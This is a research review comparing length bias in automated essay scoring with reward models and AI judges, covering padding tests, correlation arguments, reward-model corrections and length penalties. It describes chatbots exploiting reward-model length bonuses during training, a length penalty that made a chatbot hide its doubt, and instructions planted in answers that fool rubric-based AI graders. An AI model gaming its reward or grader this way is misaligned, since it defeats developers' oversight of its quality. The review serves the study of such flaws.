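A prompted grader might do better because it has no regression or fine-tuning to pass on the readers' response to length. This is hard to test, partly because prompted graders often agree poorly with readers. In the 65 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and most studies reported values above 0.30. The review mostly describes older OpenAI models, since GPT-4 appeared in 32 studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, while only five used Claude and three used Gemini.

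Traditional hand-designed linguistic features still helped these models. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model* (2026) cites an early test in which a GPT model's kappa on TOEFL essays rose from 0.39 to 0.62 when researchers added such features. Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025), in *Improving LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features*, report that prompting alone does not beat methods trained on these features, but that combining the two gave promising results.

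Newer models have not removed the gap. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam. Each model's marks correlated at 0.47 to 0.56 with the human marks, which came from essay-correction websites and may not have been very reliable. The best models did better on essays from the 2012 contest, which trained readers had marked. Their marks correlated with one reader's at 0.51 to 0.69, depending on the essay set, while the two readers' marks correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77.

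Most models gave similar marks when they scored the same essay again, so random marking does not explain why they disagreed with readers. Averaging several attempts made the marks steadier but not much more accurate. Each model applied stable standards, but some models were much stricter than others. On the 1,000-point ENEM scale, the most lenient model's average was 219 points above the strictest model's.

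### Why a weaker correlation with length proves little

The most direct comparison of how readers' and a prompted grader's marks follow length comes from Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*. They gave several openly available models three collections of essays. ASAP 2.0 contains essays by American school students with one overall mark each. The other two, DREsS and ELLIPSE, contain essays by learners of English with separate marks for three and six traits. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, agreed with the readers best, and its marks correlated with word count as follows:

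| Essays | Readers' marks and length | Llama-3.1-70B's marks and length |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Kucia and colleagues infer from the first row that the model is less sensitive to wordiness than human readers are and follows the rubric more closely.

There is a duller explanation. Suppose the model's marks are just a poor copy of the readers' marks: the readers' marks on a different scale, plus variation that has nothing to do with length. This variation could be random, or it could come from stable preferences that readers don't share. The model's correlation with length would then be

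$$r_{\text{length, model}} = r_{\text{length, readers}} \times r_{\text{readers, model}}$$

Kucia and colleagues report a kappa of 0.60 for the model on ASAP 2.0 with the full rubric. Given the averages and spreads they report, this implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the model's scores and the readers'. The readers' scores correlate with length at 0.71, so a model that reproduced them imperfectly, with errors unrelated to length, would correlate with length at about 0.71 × 0.6 = 0.43. If a fifth of the variance in the readers' scores is error, the expected correlation rises to about 0.54. The model's actual correlation with length is 0.47, between the two. Its scores are therefore less closely related to length than the readers' are on these essays, but they are also less closely related to everything else the readers respond to, and there is no sign that the model discounts length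 in particular.

On the other two collections, the model's scores correlated more strongly with length than the readers' marks did. The correlation was slightly higher on DREsS and nearly twice as high on ELLIPSE. Disagreement with the readers that was unrelated to length would have lowered the correlation, so the model's scores seem to have had some link with length of their own. However, the longer ELLIPSE essays may have been better in ways the readers' trait marks missed.

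A grader can reward padding even when its scores correlate only weakly with length. Suppose a grader scores each essay by taking its length in standard deviations and adding a random number with twice as much spread. Its scores correlate with length at only $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, well below the readers' 0.71 on ASAP 2.0. But length is the only feature of the essay that affects the score, so padding an essay raises its score, on average, by the full added length in standard deviations. Testing whether a grader rewards padding therefore requires padding essays and scoring them again.

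For *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had three GPT models, up to GPT-5 mini, and three Llama models mark essays from two of the contest sets and from DREsS. On the contest sets, the two human readers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.72, while no model got above about 0.30 with either reader. The models gave higher marks than the readers did to short or underdeveloped essays, and lower marks to longer essays with minor mistakes.

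The models may have overrated short essays and underrated long ones because they tended to avoid the ends of the scale. Readers give most short essays low marks and tend to give long ones high marks, so any grader that avoids extreme marks will show this pattern. Even a grader that used only length would show it if its marks were squeezed towards the middle, so the pattern is not evidence that the models penalized length.

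Mathew and colleagues looked at individual essays for a better explanation. Many of the low-scoring essays on which models and readers disagreed most were readable but short, and offered little support for their claims. The models often gave these essays credit for addressing the question. Every essay that readers gave the highest possible mark contained at least one error that a grammar checker could find, and the models often criticised such errors where readers had let them pass. A grader that is strict about small errors may plausibly mark down long essays partly because they have room for more of them. But Mathew and colleagues compared essays as students had written them, so they could not separate the effect of length from those of quality and errors.

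### Which features move a language model's mark

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much weight language-model graders give to different features of an essay. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, point out that such analyses are observational. They tried to change what happens inside the model while it marks.

Huang and colleagues used 25 small, openly available models and answers from BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English. They had another language model spoil good answers on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or cohesion, while keeping the length within 10% of the original. They subtracted a model's internal activity on the spoiled answers from its activity on the originals to get a "direction" for each criterion. They then shifted the model's activity along one of these directions while it was marking.

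Pushing along the grammar direction helped an answer with spoiled grammar only slightly more than pushing along the vocabulary direction did, by about 2% of the effect. The difference should have been much larger if the model judged each criterion separately. Pushing along spelling and punctuation affected the mark most, even more than pushing along a direction derived from readers' overall marks. Huang and colleagues say this suggests, but does not prove, that the models' marks rely on surface features.

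The models were much smaller than those a testing company would probably use for direct scoring, and they had no training in following instructions. Their marks typically correlated with readers' marks at only about 0.4. The experiment also didn't test the effect of length directly, because the spoiled answers kept nearly the same length. But it gives a reason to doubt that a rubric instruction to judge content and disregard length would work, since criteria that are separate in the rubric may not be separate inside the model.

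### A padding test on a hybrid grader

Walsh and Ivan padded students' answers and scored them again. Their grader marks a situational judgement test, in which students read or watch a short scenario and explain how they would respond. In one scenario, two friends who lead a group project disagree about a strict schedule. The test measures skills such as collaboration, so a good answer might suggest ways to share decisions or settle the conflict.

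The grader first uses language models from the GPT-5 series to check an answer for behaviours of this kind. A regression then converts the results into a score from 1 to 5, using weights fitted to trained readers' ratings. Walsh and Ivan developed the grader on 26,571 answers and report that it performed about as well as the readers. For the padding test, they added four kinds of text to 545 answers spread across the range of scores.

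| Text added | Average length in words | Average score | Change in standard deviations (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | – |
| A second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Duplication lowered the scores, and restating the scenario made no difference even though it lengthened the average answer by 77%. The stock sentence had only 12 words but raised the average score by 0.17 points. The scores therefore depended on what the added words said, and apparently not on how many there were. This is unsurprising if the grader's language model is designed to detect signs of collaboration, because a second copy contains no new ones, whereas a promise to be respectful and non-judgmental might count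 as one.

The stock sentence is more worrying for a real test, because a student can memorise it and use it in almost any answer. It also reduced the spread of the scores from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained more than average. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence and acknowledge that several together might have a larger effect. The sentence resembles the shell language that ETS found in GRE essays, except that it earned credit for what it claimed rather than for its length.

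The grader passed two other tests. In the first, which a word counter would have failed, Walsh and Ivan paired answers with questions on a different skill, and the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69. In the second, which is irrelevant to a word counter, they changed up to 30% of the characters at random, and scores hardly changed even though the text was barely legible.

These results are encouraging, but they come from answers averaging 54 words, not essays, and the test deliberately ignores the quality of the writing. Both authors work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test. That is no reason to reject the figures, and they did report the trick that worked, but an independent test would carry more weight.

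### What could explain the difference

The studies use such different methods that their results can't go on a single scale:

| Study | Grader | Training signal | Manipulation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and Strube | Recurrent network | Readers' marks | Essays unchanged; network given relative length | Kappa up from 0.736 to 0.766 on contest essays; no gain on TOEFL |
| Ravindran and Choi | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Readers' marks | Essay repeated once or twice; 26 words of filler | +0.93 or +1.28 points out of 6; −0.05 for filler |
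| Kucia and colleagues | Prompted Llama-3.1-70B | None from marked essays | None | Correlation with length below readers' on ASAP 2.0, above it on ELLIPSE |
| Mathew and colleagues | Prompted GPT and Llama models | None from marked essays | None | Short essays marked higher than by readers, long ones with small errors lower |
| Walsh and Ivan | GPT-5-series features with a regression | Readers' ratings, for the weights only | Answer repeated; scenario restated; stock sentence | −0.29, +0.01 and +0.17 points on a scale from 1 to 5 |

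The same duplication raised scores by almost a point in one test and lowered them by 0.29 in the other. Walsh and Ivan attribute this difference to large language models, and suggest that such systems may overcome the older ones' dependence on length. That may be right, but the two graders differ in at least four ways: the underlying model, how it learned to score, the length of the answers, and what the scores are supposed to measure.

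The length and purpose of the answers alone could account for much of the difference. Repeating an answer also added little to the scores from the short-answer engines that Higgins and Heilman tested, which did not use language models. A reader checking whether a student mentioned a particular idea has little reason to reward repetition, and software trained on such readers' marks may also give it little credit. A better comparison would run a fine-tuned, a prompted and a hybrid grader on the same essays, first as written and then padded.

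The training signal is still the most likely reason for the large gain in Ravindran and Choi's test. Their network could use anything in the text that predicted readers' marks, and length predicts them well. The regression in Walsh and Ivan's grader could use only the behaviours its developers had chosen. Duolingo applies a stricter version of this restriction to its English test, according to Huang and colleagues. It divides writing ability into components, and a language model's rating can affect the final score only through the component it belongs to. The company can then measure how much each component contributed to a score, which is much harder with a network that predicts a mark directly from the text.

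Deliberately chosen features can still reflect essay length, however. E-rater's developers chose its features, yet those for organisation and development together still tracked word count. A language model asked to rate how well an essay "develops its ideas" might rate longer essays higher, and a regression would then weight those ratings heavily because readers' marks also rise with length. Walsh and Ivan's features apparently avoided this, but they measured specific behaviours, which are easier to separate from length than development is.

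Any such result also applies only to the model version tested. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that every change shifted the average marks. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, for example, lowered the ENEM marks by 133 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Scoring 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. Those were changes in strictness, and Sunkavalli did not test whether the models' response to length also changed. A testing programme could check both with little extra work by adding padded copies to the essays it rescores after each update.

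## What the essay record implies for reward models and AI judges

Chatbot developers, like testing programmes, need marks for far more text than people can read. They therefore collect a sample of human judgements and have software mark the rest.

A reward model is one kind of software that does this. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a network to give every answer a number, *r*, so that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice:

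$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean that each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%. Next, the chatbot answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty if the chatbot drifts too far from its original behaviour.

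An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt to score an answer or pick the better of two, so it works like a prompted essay grader. Developers often use AI judges to rank chatbots by win rate, the share of comparisons that a chatbot wins.

Several authors have connected essay scoring with AI graders. In *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), Thomas and Uminsky list essay software that rewards "sophisticated garbage" among the harms of relying too heavily on metrics. They relate such cases to Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how to grade law exams, cites the essays that stumped e-rater alongside attacks on AI judges. Walsh and Ivan compared their grader, which contains an AI judge, with Ravindran and Choi's, and *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic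 Rubrics* applies research on AI judges to essays. These authors do not extend the comparison to training chatbots with reward models. That extension and the four-part argument below are inferences from separate bodies of research.

### Four premises

The essay record is a precedent for AI graders to the extent that four things are true:

1. Human judgements rise with length, partly for good reason.
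2. A grader fitted to those judgements comes to reward length.
3. Agreement with people on ordinary texts does not test how the grader scores texts written to score well.
4. A writer rewarded by the grader will produce such texts.

Word count correlated at 0.62 with readers' marks on the SAT essay, and *Polyrating* found that length also raises a chatbot's rating with human judges. Some of that advantage is probably deserved. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis in which longer answers won more comparisons mainly because they contained more information. But the judges were language models, so the analysis is only indirect evidence about people.

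E-rater's scores for the NAEP essays followed word count more closely than the human readers' scores did. Reward models' scores can also correlate with length, even after developers try to remove the correlation. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compares several methods for removing it, and the most successful still left a correlation of 0.47 between reward and length.

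Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models more directly in *One Bias After Another*. For each school maths problem in a set, they had a language model write a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct answer. The wordy answers averaged 477 words and the short correct ones 171. A reward model unaffected by wordiness should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or wordy.

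The oldest of the five reward models, built on the same kind of network as Ravindran and Choi's essay grader, did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths. It chose the correct answer much more often when that answer was wordy, so it was evidently rewarding the extra words. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. A grader fitted to human judgements may therefore learn to reward length by default, but developers can remove or even reverse that preference.

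Ravindran and Choi's grader agreed closely with readers on ordinary essays but rewarded duplicated ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result about corrections to reward models, using four cases that differ only in the chatbot that goes into training. The reward model, correction and test texts are the same, so any score computed from the test texts is identical in all four cases. After training, one chatbot is better, another is better but has a new fault, a third has swapped one bias for another without improving, and the fourth is worse.

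The proof holds even if the testers know the true quality of every test text. It means that a good result on a fixed set of texts, even one that includes padded texts, can't guarantee a good result after training. Such tests can still be useful, because the proof shows only that cases like these exist. Nagl similarly argues that testing AI judges with padded answers and other tricks can show only that known attacks fail.

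Lamparth and colleagues also applied a published correction to five reward models, and it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on a set of general requests. That figure is misleading because it pools answers to different requests, some of which need longer answers than others, while training compares answers to the same request. Among answers to the same request, four of the corrected models gave lower scores to longer answers, and in three of them the relation between length and score was stronger than before the correction. On maths problems, all five gave higher scores to longer answers.

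Test takers have written to suit a grader, for example by using memorised templates on the Pearson Test of English. Training can change chatbots in a similar way. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that a chatbot's average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words) when they trained it with a reward model. Training with a reward model that penalises wordiness, as some of the newer ones do, could instead make answers too short.

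### Where the parallel is weak

A student in an exam writes one essay in perhaps 30 minutes and does not see how each change affects the software's score. Even Perelman, who paid for access to e-rater, reported scores for only 38 of his longer nonsense essays. A chatbot in training gets a score for every answer it writes, which makes a small reward for length much easier to exploit.

Both Li and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues used a training method that has the chatbot write a group of answers to each request. The method then compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

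$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer *i*, and $\bar{R}$ and $s_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely. Suppose all the answers are equally good, but the reward model adds a tiny bonus *g* for each word, so that $R_i = q + gL_i$, where *q* is their shared quality and $L_i$ is the length of answer *i*. Then

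$$A_i = \frac{g(L_i-\bar{L})}{g\,s_L} = \frac{L_i-\bar{L}}{s_L}$$

If answers differ only in length, the size of the bonus cancels out, so a thousandth of a point per word pushes the chatbot towards longer answers as hard as a whole point would. Real answers also differ in quality, and rewards contain random error, so length will rarely dominate like this. But over thousands of requests, random errors tend to average out, while a length bonus keeps favoring longer answers. Reward models are therefore more exposed than essay software, because a student would never notice so small a bonus.

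The contrast is smaller for a student who writes at home with AI tools. Hao (2026) observes in *AI-assisted Writing* that these tools now help people draft and revise, which challenges assumptions behind existing scoring systems. A student could also use them to produce many versions of an essay and submit the one a practice grader scored highest.

Exams have another protection that training lacks, because people can read every essay. A person read every GMAT essay, so fooling e-rater could gain a writer very little. Nagl wants an examiner to read every law exam even when an AI judge proposes the marks, and notes that German law requires this. Nobody could read every answer that a chatbot writes in training. People can read a sample, and Potkalitsky's *If Testing Companies Use AI to Grade, Why Can't We?* reports that Ohio has people check 25% of the machine-scored responses in its state tests.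 But the reward for an unread answer still affects the chatbot. Developers can at least discard a badly trained chatbot and start again, whereas a student may already have used an inflated score to apply to college.

The parallel is weakest for prompted AI judges, because nobody has fitted them to the marks of one group of readers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares five such judges. Most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked answers down for added filler but still favoured complete answers over shortened ones, as a good essay reader should. Because a judge's response to length depends on the model, developers need to test the one they use.

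A judge can still acquire a preference for length indirectly if its developer trained it with a reward model that had one. Unlike e-rater, prompted judges are also vulnerable to instructions that a writer puts inside the answer. In a study that Nagl cites, such attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average against graders that used rubrics.

Other evidence that AI judges ignore or dislike length is less convincing. *DEER* (2025), a test of AI systems that write research reports, found almost no relation between length and an AI judge's scores across 800 reports. But the paper compared reports as the systems had written them, so the weak correlation can't rule out a reward for padding.

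Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, had four small models mark 1,199 essays from the 2012 contest. In 11 of 12 set-ups, the models' marks fell relative to the human readers' marks as essays got longer. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with the preference for length that others have found in large AI judges. But, like the similar pattern Mathew and colleagues found, this doesn't show that the models disliked length. The models were also poor graders. The best set-up had an average kappa of 0.39, compared with 0.52 for a length-only grader and 0.77 between two human readers.

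### Remedies on both sides

Developers of essay software and of chatbots have tried similar remedies for the influence of length:

| Approach | Essay scoring | Reward models and AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by length | Errors per word | Reward per word or token |
| Discourage long texts | Word limits | Limits and length penalties |
| Adjust for length statistically | Correlations with length held constant | Length-adjusted win rates, calibration of rewards |
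| Look for unusual texts | Advisories and a human reader | Checks on what a chatbot writes after trial training |

Dividing by length works better for error counts than for rewards. An error count has a natural zero, since an essay can have no errors, but a reward scale doesn't, because training fixes only the differences between rewards. Suppose a 100-word answer gets a reward of 1 and a 200-word answer gets 3. The longer answer has the higher reward per word, 0.015 to 0.010. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change what the model predicts about people's choices, but it gives the shorter answer the higher reward per word, 0.110 to 0.065. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists division by length among the standard corrections, but the result is arbitrary unless developers also fix the zero point.

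Length limits do the most harm where long texts are often good. E-rater's old 800-word limit rejected many excellent GRE essays. Li and colleagues report that limiting solutions to about 4,000 tokens during training lowered a model's score on a hard maths competition from 41.0 to 32.5, but on an easier set of problems only from 87.2 to 86.5. The reward came from checking the answers, not from a reward model, so a grader's bias towards wordiness can't explain why longer solutions did better.

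A penalty that subtracts a little for every token avoids a sudden cut-off, but it lets a chatbot make up for a worse answer by writing a shorter one. Li and colleagues found that subtracting such penalties lowered performance at every strength they tried. They propose multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$R' = R \times \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,L/\bar{L}}$$

Here $L$ is the answer's length, $\bar{L}$ is the average length of answers to the same request, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer with a reward of zero stays at zero however short it is. On the hard competition, this method scored 44.0 with about a third fewer tokens than ordinary training. It also needs no fixed length limit, because the average is higher for hard problems that need longer answers. Like division, it requires rewards with a meaningful zero.

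Lamparth and colleagues found a less obvious drawback of length penalties when they trained a small chatbot with a reward model that subtracted points for length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and multiple-choice accuracy did not change. But accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the chatbot's stated confidence rose slightly. Without the penalty, neither of these two measures changed from its starting level, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers suggest that it discouraged the chatbot from expressing doubt, which takes extra words.

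The first NAEP committee had a related problem when it cut e-rater's weight on word count, but in that case length itself still influenced the scores through the features for organisation and development.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the influence of length inside the reward model. They measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between wordy and concise correct answers, then removed it before the model computed a reward. This narrowed the gaps in their maths test without noticeably lowering accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues, with the same two lead authors, later used the corrected reward models to pick the best of several answers. The correction improved the chosen answers on four of the five reward models but made them worse in one case.

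Length-adjusted win rates correct the ranking rather than the judge. A regression predicts the judge's choices from which chatbots are being compared and how much their answers differ in length, and analysts then set the length term to zero. The result estimates how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, this made rankings harder to manipulate with wordy answers and brought them closer to rankings based on people's votes. But the adjustment also removes any real quality that goes with length, as do Lee and colleagues' correlations for TOEFL essays of equal length. And it doesn't help a developer who trains a chatbot on the judge's unadjusted scores.

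E-rater's advisories caught repeated paragraphs because ETS had seen writers use them. Reward models need a check that can catch tricks nobody has seen yet. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a corrected reward model on at least two chatbots, either by using it to train them briefly or by selecting the answers it scores highest. Developers should then measure whether the answers are correct and whether their length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) have changed. This can detect a new bias only if it affects something the developers measure. None of the 30 published studies of corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed had reported enough of this evidence to show that a bias was gone and that no other had replaced it.
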